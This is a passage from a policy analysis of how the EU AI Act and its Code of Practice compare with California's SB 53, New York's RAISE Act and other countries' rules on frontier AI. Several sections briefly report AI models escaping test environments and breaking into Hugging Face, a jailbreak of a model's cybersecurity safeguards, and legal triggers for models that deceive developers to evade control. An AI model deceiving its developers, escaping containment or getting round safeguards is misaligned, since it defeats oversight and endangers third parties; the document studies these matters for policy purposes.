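Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted the Code's safety chapter, but they define severe harm differently. An attack that killed 200 people would meet Anthropic's and xAI's definitions but could fall far short of OpenAI's. If the Code has made companies' frameworks more alike, it has done so more in their headings and procedures than in how much harm the companies will tolerate.

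Public documents also give an incomplete view of compliance, because signatories need not publish their full frameworks. xAI may have named its decision-makers in a version that only officials can read. Mistral may also have a framework that only officials can read, if it has a model with systemic risk. However, it still has no public framework, even though it joined the Seoul commitments.

The published procedures appear to apply worldwide, since their thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of where its customers are. The theory of divisibility predicts this for decisions about a single model that serves every market. The resulting protections can still vary. Meta, for example, judges its safeguards against the attackers that are realistic for a given "deployment strategy", so one framework could justify different controls for different customers.

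The Code's wording has also spread beyond the companies that signed it. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, drew mainly on the Code for its template framework. A developer in a country with no AI law could adopt parts of the Code by starting from METR's text, and would keep them whatever the EU did next.

### A duty that outsiders can check

Wording is weak evidence of how companies behave, but outsiders can check whether developers meet one EU duty, which is to publish a summary of each model's training content. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers counted 39 summaries in the first week of August and judged that another 20 models lacked one. They left out older models whose deadline is in 2027. By that count, developers had published about two-thirds of the summaries due by then.

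The duty to publish training summaries had applied since August 2025, but the researchers reported that many more providers had published them by the time enforcement began a year later. This timing suggests that the Omnibus had not convinced developers that the Commission would never enforce the model rules. But a training summary costs far less than a delayed launch, so this compliance does not show that companies would accept an expensive safety measure as readily.

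### The weakened promises to pause

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Earlier versions of its voluntary policy committed the company to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Since revising the policy in February 2026, it has promised only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. The revised policy also separates the steps Anthropic will take from more ambitious ones it recommends to the industry, and it replaces some firm commitments with public goals.

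The new policy relies partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, any of which could help an attacker build a weapon. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker could use the other four, so each company can correctly calculate that its own model adds almost no risk. All five models can then stay on the market, even though withdrawing them all would remove the danger.

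Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must explicitly approve the risk report when marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months and will commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. Under the current policy, Anthropic gives outsiders more information than before but makes weaker commitments about what it will do.

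OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to the risk from other companies' models. It may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, the company publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than its rivals'. Google has dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated from its own commitments. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

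The timing gives little support to the idea that the EU caused these changes. OpenAI made its change seven months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Anthropic changed its policy three months after the proposal, which is consistent with EU influence, but the policy's new conditions refer to competitors, and the Omnibus did not change Anthropic's legal duties. The AI Office's July 2026 warning about marginal-risk clauses also discouraged such changes.

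The EU left room for such changes by letting companies set their own limits on acceptable risk. A legal limit would have made it harder for companies to abandon their promises to pause, but the Code never had one, so this weakness predates the retreat.

California's transparency law, SB 53, did not prevent the change either. In December 2025, Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from abandoning their safety commitments "quietly" as competition grew. Two months later, the company publicly weakened its own promise to pause. A transparency law can make such a decision visible, but a company willing to defend the decision can still make it.

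Around June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also said he would support a pause. Their support depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. None of them offered to stop first, and they left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

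### What the index's grades can show

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas that matched their expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then across the six areas. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

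| Company | Position on the Code | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.66 | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | Refused | 1.32 | C- | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not signed | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
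| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Signed | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

The four companies that signed the full Code average 1.82, and the four that signed none of it average about 0.89. The difference is entirely due to the top three companies. The other two that signed all or part of the Code, xAI and Mistral, average 0.49, less than the four that didn't sign.

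Chance could also produce the gap. Leaving out xAI, there are 70 ways to choose four signatories from the other eight companies. In five of them, or about 7%, the chosen four would outscore the other four by at least as much as the real signatories do. Nine companies are too few to rule out chance, and a larger sample would not remove the other differences between them. The top three were already at the frontier, with large safety teams and years of published research, before the Code existed.

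The comparison also lacks a control group of companies that are not subject to EU law. Meta has the same duties under the AI Act as Google for any comparable model it sells in Europe, whether or not it has signed the Code. The scores could therefore show at most the effect of signing the Code, not the effect of the Act.

Signing the Code is one of the 37 indicators, which gives signatories a small advantage. With equal weights, it would count for a tenth of one area's score, or a sixtieth of the total. Moving from the lowest to the highest mark on it would add only about 0.07 points, far too little to explain the gap.

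Disclosure probably matters more. The institute sent every company a survey, and the five that answered got the five highest scores. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit. The institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. A developer that protects its models well but publishes little could score badly. This may partly explain Mistral's last place, although Mistral also did poorly on safety benchmarks.

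Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, is the only company whose grade rose after the winter edition. OpenAI, a signatory, fell from C+ to C in the table of grades, though the accompanying text still gives it a C+. Signing the Code therefore did not consistently go with improvement. The changes are also hard to interpret because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel.

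The index's reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models covered. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost no company had an independent party review its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that external testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". The companies had published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached, but the reviewers still found few numerical thresholds and little independent oversight.

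The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could impose a fine. The index therefore describes companies that had legal duties but faced no EU penalties for ignoring them. It cannot show whether enforcement has since changed their behaviour.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

A much larger study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation seems to offer stronger evidence of EU influence. Nearly half of the companies that cited the AI Act in their governance disclosures had no legal obligation to follow it, according to Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect.

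The underlying data appear in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers favoured industries where AI poses greater risks to workers, chose large companies within them, and aimed to draw about 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. A language model searched annual reports, company policies and websites for explicit statements about AI. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their entries.

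Only 13% of the companies said that they followed a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. Multiplying the percentages gives the approximate numbers:

| Group | Calculation | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | | 2,972 |
| Follow a formal framework | 13% of 2,972 | about 386 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% of 386 | about 205 |
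| Cite it from outside the EU | 47% of 205 | about 96 |

"Nearly half" therefore means about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. The share is also high partly because the sample includes 2,296 companies from outside continental Europe and only 676 from within it, some of them Swiss or Norwegian. EU companies are still much more likely to cite the Act. At least 16% of them do, compared with at most about 4% of the others.

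The claim about legal obligation does not hold up, because the analysis counted companies headquartered outside the EU and the Act applies to many of those. An American bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants in Ireland has to follow the Act, so its citation of the Act shows the law's direct reach. To find a Brussels effect, researchers would have to identify companies that apply the Act's requirements to customers or products it does not cover. Hajdari acknowledges elsewhere in the article that the Act can bind foreign companies.

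The Foundation and UNESCO note that companies in supply chains linked to the EU often meet the Act's requirements from the start to avoid expensive changes later. If so, some European practices may reach products sold elsewhere. Among companies with a framework, far more cited the Act than its voluntary alternatives, the American NIST risk framework (12%) and international ISO standards (10%). This supports the narrower claim that the Act has become a common reference for large companies.

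Citing the Act is weak evidence of compliance. Across the whole sample, 12.4% of companies reported a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU ones on having an AI plan, board oversight and openness about data, according to Hajdari. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four report checking whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The study counted only explicit statements, so some companies may do more than these figures show.

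*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the same analysis, argues that the real test is whether people can challenge harmful outcomes. It also notes that some American companies complied with earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services. A company could cite the AI Act in its annual report and still limit its changes to Europe.

The study is also of limited use for understanding frontier safety because it mostly concerns companies that use AI in ordinary business. Their main EU duties come from the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed, so a utility that cites the Act is probably not referring to tests for biological weapons.

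### Other causes of the same changes

California's SB 53 is the strongest rival explanation for the fuller frameworks. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and took effect on 1 January 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic published its compliance framework. The Code usually requires companies only to give the AI Office a confidential copy, so SB 53 better explains why they made these documents public. The Code explains some of the contents, especially the sections on manipulation, but much of the rest could come from either source, because both require companies to set thresholds, reduce risks and assign responsibility.

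Competition best explains why companies weakened their promises to pause. It can also discourage them from testing longer than their rivals. An EU rule binding every seller in Europe could reduce that pressure, but only if companies expected the Commission to enforce it against their competitors too.

Customers can push developers to tighten or loosen their safety practices. Hajdari reports that, according to the Foundation's analysis, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned with parts of the Code to keep access to the European market. Business customers anywhere may want proof of good management, and Anthropic has obtained an international certificate for its AI management. Military customers have had a different effect. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use. Anthropic kept some limits and lost a Pentagon contract when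 it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

Companies also respond to what their own models can do. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic first gave access only to selected partners for defensive work, and later to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The Code lists staged access among its measures, but a developer would have reason to restrict such a model even without an EU rule.

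The incidents of July 2026 make the causes even harder to separate. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to improve their test environments as soon as they learned of the break-ins, before the AI Office sent its first formal questions on security. If either company tightened its containment that autumn, outsiders would need its internal records to tell whether it was responding to the break-ins, the regulator or both.

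## How the United States responded, in Washington and in the states

California's SB 53 explains better than the Code why developers began to publish fuller safety frameworks. If California copied its law from the EU, those frameworks are still partly a result of European rules. Otherwise, American developers must now follow safety rules from a second source, which the EU's retreat could not directly weaken. Meanwhile, the federal government has pressed the EU to relax its digital laws, tried to override the states' AI laws and, in June 2026, issued an order that took two frontier models offline.

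### American pressure on EU rules

The Trump administration objected to the Code as soon as the Commission confirmed it as a compliance tool on 1 August 2025. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused, but companies did have an incentive to sign because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

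CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to lobby against the EU's digital rules, and that Washington considered sanctions on European officials who helped draft them. After the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that it did not go far enough. He made lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium depend on the EU scaling back the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

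The Commission gives two domestic reasons for the Omnibus, the cost of EU rules to European companies and the delay in technical standards. The order of events mostly supports this account. The Draghi report and the Budapest declaration date from autumn 2024, before Trump returned to office, and Lutnick set the steel condition only after the Commission had published its proposal. The Omnibus also matches American demands poorly. It did not amend the two platform laws that Lutnick wanted changed, and it kept every safety duty underlying the Code. The day before the proposal, the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act.

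American pressure may still have contributed. American companies also benefit from later high-risk rules, which gave a Commission already inclined to delay them another reason to do so. CEPA does not settle how much the EU was yielding to its own economic worries and how much to what CEPA calls a "Washington Pull". Pressure might also work better on enforcement than on legislation, because a decision not to open a case attracts little attention. The Commission's fine on Google and its questions to American developers in 2026 suggest that it has not given way on enforcement so far.

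### What SB 53 requires

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was much stricter than SB 53, the law it eventually enacted. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and set up an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, drew on that report for SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

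SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

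The 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its initial training run is at eight times the EU's threshold but below California's. If reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and SB 53 applies as well.

| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
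| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year for the fuller duties |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office; the public may get a summary | Published on the developer's website, with redactions it must justify |
| Harms covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving help with such weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control |
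| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Covered |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No |

California's harm categories are narrower than the Code's. Its cyber category covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, a limit the Code's category doesn't have. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the attack falls outside California's category.

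SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of models they use only in-house, including the risk that a model evades oversight. By default, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months.

SB 53's penalties are far smaller than the EU's. A fine of $1 million per violation would not persuade a company to spend €50 million on testing. The law depends more on publicity, and on a rule that a company can violate it by breaking its own published framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cautions that it is legally unclear what counts as such a violation. The rule also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because vague promises are harder to break.

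### Incidents that neither law catches

Both laws can miss serious incidents, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). The paper bases this criticism on the wording of the laws' definitions. It also tried its own eight-step procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response on ten cases, but did not test the laws this way. The procedure called for escalation in five cases and an alert in two, and discarded three.

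Gomez and colleagues object mainly that both laws usually apply only after harm has occurred. If thieves copy a model's parameters, the developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do with the copy. They quote SB 53 as covering thefts that lead to death, injury or property damage, but that definition comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers. The definition for incident reports leaves out property damage, so the gap is wider than they describe. The Code improves on the AI Act's general definition by making theft of the parameters reportable in itself.

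The laws also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but together they were a severe one. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU already requires banks to group computer failures with the same cause, but neither AI law has an equivalent rule.

Only one of SB 53's reporting triggers does not require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to escape its controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This trigger is so narrow that it may not cover the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so the deception trigger was probably the only one that could apply. OpenAI could have disputed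 whether its models had deceived it and what its cybersecurity test was designed to provoke.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, but now wanted the law to require developers to watch for break-ins and similar incidents while they train and test models, and to strengthen security throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, who warned that such rules could become a "moat" against smaller rivals but said the protections might still be necessary. The current revenue threshold limits the risk to smaller rivals because it exempts start-ups from SB 53's most expensive duties.

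### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. The bill as introduced required outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators removed the audits, and the final text replaces that threshold with California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

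Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her first proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders then strengthened. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

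New York's law is similar to SB 53 but stricter in places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must register with the state every two years and pay towards the cost of supervision. The Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York could tighten its requirements without passing another law.

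### The attempt to override state law

Congress can preempt state laws by passing a federal law that replaces or blocks them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Republicans also dropped a block on state AI laws from a defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to discourage state regulation. But generally only an act of Congress can preempt laws like California's, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains.

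A narrower attempt followed in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The act would place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the block to most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature at the time.

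The draft would also put much of the states' approach into federal law. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and report incidents, including those that caused no harm, to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Within a year, and every six months after that, they would need a federally licensed auditor to check whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic risks. This would be stricter than the Code, which lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it cannot find anyone qualified. But the draft omits California's trigger for models that deceive their developers.

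Supporters of frontier regulation objected to the terms of the federal draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the plan the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unchanged. It wanted a narrower block on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

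In late November 2026, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has contested every federal move against these laws since December 2025. A federal statute could erase them more easily, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

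### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, about a week after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever those users were. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

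Anthropic said the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited what Fable 5 would do in cybersecurity work such as finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. By November, the company was again offering a Fable model to the public, version 5.2.

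The department relied on export controls, which normally govern transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented because the order covered the mere use of a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives a reply. The government acted through a secret letter, which Bloomberg published four days later.

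The Commission can also take a model off the market quickly, but it needs initial evidence of a breach of the AI Act. The American order had no comparable frontier safety law behind it, yet it reached further. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide, including in Europe, where the Commission had not asked for this. The order took effect in Europe through non-divisibility, the same condition that is supposed to spread European rules abroad.

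Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Meanwhile, an executive order that June had set up a voluntary framework for routine testing, under which some developers could share models with the government before release for national security and cybersecurity checks.

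### Amodei's proposal and the EU's existing powers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already compared frontier models to aircraft in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that political institutions move far more slowly than AI, and wanted the government to require testing and audits and to block or reverse unsafe releases. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* extended the idea to training. The table compares its main proposals with EU law.

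| Amodei's proposal | Does EU law already have it? |
|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Outside testing | Partly. The Code requires it with exceptions, and the AI Office can appoint evaluators |
| Evaluators inside the laboratories | Not permanently. Appointed evaluators can ask for the same access as staff |
| Government power to block risky training | Unclear. The Commission can keep a model off the market, but lawyers dispute its powers before release |
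| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | No |

The EU has most of the first two items but little of the last two, which matter most for the danger Amodei wanted to slow down, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors before anyone outside the company has examined them.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and burden their competitors. Anthropic could afford evaluators and audits more easily than a new rival. But a compulsory wait would also hold back the leading developers, which are the most likely to have a much stronger model ready. Sacks's objection therefore applies more to the plan's fixed costs than to the delay.

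### Where the American rules came from

SB 53 seems to have come from California and the companies themselves. The law's findings credit the governor's working group and describe publishing safety frameworks as something the major developers already did voluntarily. When the bill's sponsors explained its main provisions, they cited the working group's report, companies' existing promises and a Stanford transparency index, but not the EU. SB 53 and the Code are probably similar because both turned the leading developers' own frameworks into legal expectations.

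The clearest link to the EU came from OpenAI, which wanted fewer state duties. In August 2025, shortly after the company announced that it would sign the Code, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on its behalf in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" and asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

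OpenAI had accepted European rules and was pressing California to align with them, which is close to what the theory of the Brussels effect predicts. But OpenAI wanted California to accept the Code in place of the state's own requirements, and the state did not agree. SB 53 lets developers substitute other rules only for incident reporting, and only if those rules are federal and at least as strict. The EU could still have some influence through a smaller provision of SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks.

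After SB 53 passed, American legislators had a domestic model to follow. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York adopted much of its language. In February 2026 Wiener said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The federal draft then followed the state laws closely.

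American safety rules therefore developed mostly in parallel with the EU's. Washington opposed European regulation through trade threats and objections to the Code, and it also opposed the states' laws. The Fable order was based on national security law and arose from a dispute over one model's safeguards.

The EU's retreat has had no visible effect on these rules. Newsom signed SB 53 two months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Hochul narrowed the RAISE Act a few weeks after the proposal, but the stated reason was the bill's lack of precision, and the replacement text came from California. During 2026, while the EU was postponing its high-risk duties, the federal draft, OpenAI's request to California and Amodei's plan all called for stricter oversight of frontier models than American law then required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered it too early to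 assess in detail whether the EU's or California's requirements have made models safer.

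## How governments elsewhere have legislated

California and New York wrote rules for companies in their own country. Most other governments, like the EU, have to regulate frontier models that foreign companies build. These governments are the most likely to copy European law, which is the de jure form of the Brussels effect. They may also be the first to lose interest if the EU backs away from its own rules. By mid-2026 most of them had published something on general-purpose AI, but very few had imposed binding duties on the developers. The EU's retreat explains little of this, because most of these countries had chosen lighter rules or let their bills stall before the retreat began.

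### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of these governments. It covers the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. No company headquartered in any of them had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere come closest, but published estimates put both below it. The researchers chose the twenty partly for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the survey's percentages do not describe the rest of the world.

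They looked for rules in four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment:** somebody must assess harm on the scale of a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation and verification:** somebody must test a model or system, or check claims about it, and the rule states what to test.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** the rule bans a use, an ability or an outcome, or provides for noticing serious incidents and breaches.
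- **Serious incident reporting:** somebody must notify an authority or another body after grave harm, such as a death.

The researchers recorded a confirmed absence in an area only after they had searched the official sources, found nothing, and sent their findings on that jurisdiction to an outside expert. When they could not finish a search, they marked the area as uncertain. This distinguishes countries that have no rule from those that nobody checked, which ordinary lists of AI laws cannot do. South Africa, for instance, has a confirmed absence in all four areas, and its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. A language model helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

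Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules in at least three areas, or fifteen if subnational rules are excluded. Only 85 of the 382 provisions counted in the paper, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of these, with 26 and 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

The gap between the number of provisions and their legal force is widest for evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on it, of which six are binding, and 90 of the 136 let the organisation test its own model or system. They conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But they also list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The two findings may be compatible, because a provision can be part of a binding law without requiring anyone to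 run a test. According to CEPA, developers of "high-impact" systems in South Korea can seek outside certification but don't have to.

Provisions on the gravest risks are even more concentrated in Europe. Six provisions call for an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk during development or before release. Five are in EU documents, and the sixth is in a voluntary testing framework from Singapore. All five provisions that call for assessing loss of control at those stages are European. Some of this pattern comes from the method, since the researchers acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act. But that cannot explain why so few other governments wrote these duties into law.

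The mapping cannot show what the EU's retreat caused. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the researchers closed their dataset three days later, before the Commission's enforcement powers over models began. They have no earlier data for comparison, so a country with weak rules in July 2026 may have had equally weak rules in 2024. They suggest repeating the exercise after twelve months. A second round would show changes, but researchers would still need drafting records or interviews to learn whether a government was reacting to Brussels, Washington or its own industry.

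### Which parts of the Act other countries copied

Schwab and colleagues found that other governments mostly adopted the AI Act's classification of high-risk systems. None adopted the general-purpose model category by name, and only South Korea came close, by using a computing threshold. The EU therefore postponed the very rules that other governments had imitated, those for high-risk systems. The delay may well discourage countries that are drafting high-risk rules, but it could do much less harm to foreign laws on frontier models because hardly any existed.

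Few countries imitated the AI Act in any form. CEPA, apparently writing before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Norway, which is closely tied to the EU's single market, was adopting the Act itself. Peru stood out for two AI laws that echoed the European approach, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Peru looks less like an exception in the mapping, which records prohibitions there but nothing on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting.

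CEPA offers three explanations, none of which involves the retreat. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even European lawyers find hard to follow. The EU also acted ahead of international talks at the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. And the Act makes companies pay for assessments before they sell a product, while Britain and Japan let them release it first and monitor it afterwards.

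An AI bill has been before Chile's legislature since 2024. Schwab and colleagues consulted two Chilean experts, one of whom described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the AI Act. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it, and neither expert expected it to advance in its present form. Domestic opposition and the change of government seem enough to explain the bill's poor prospects.

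### Six countries before and after the EU's proposal

The table shows what six governments did on either side of November 2025, when the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules.

| Country | Before the proposal | After the proposal | Binding safety duty on developers of general-purpose models, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Risk-based bill, stalled | Strategy to expand the national testing institute | No |
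| Brazil | Risk-based bill passed the Senate in late 2024 | Bill still in committee; new election rules on synthetic material | Only if the bill passes |
| South Korea | AI law passed in December 2024 | Law took effect in January 2026 | Yes, to assess and manage risk |
| Japan | Light AI law took effect in September 2025 | Testing rules for government suppliers, June 2026 | No |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by a state institute | Criminal law covering some AI misuse, April 2026 | No |
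| Kenya | National AI strategy | AI bill, February 2026 | Only if the bill passes |

Timing is weak evidence of motive. A minister's statement naming the European delay as a reason to postpone a bill would be much better evidence, but Schwab and colleagues coded legal duties, not the reasons governments gave for them.

**Canada.** Canadian legislators began work in 2022 on an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which CEPA describes as mirroring Europe's efforts. The bill had already stalled when CEPA wrote, and Schwab and colleagues do not list it among the four national AI bills pending in mid-2026. A Canadian expert told them that a general AI law was unlikely because the government prioritizes turning AI research into business. Canada also has a voluntary code, but the expert thought it carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it. The 2026 strategy promises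 more capacity to test models but imposes no duty on the companies that build them.

Brazil's AI bill, introduced in 2023, sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the AI Act does. Industry pressure had weakened some of its high-risk provisions before the EU proposed any delay to the AI Act. The bill would require providers to report serious incidents, but it leaves the deadline to sectoral authorities, which have not yet set one.

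While the bill is pending, other Brazilian institutions have made rules for their own fields. The council that governs the courts requires them to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the electoral court has rules on synthetic campaign material. Brazil ranks second in binding provisions because of these rules, but none of them applies to model developers.

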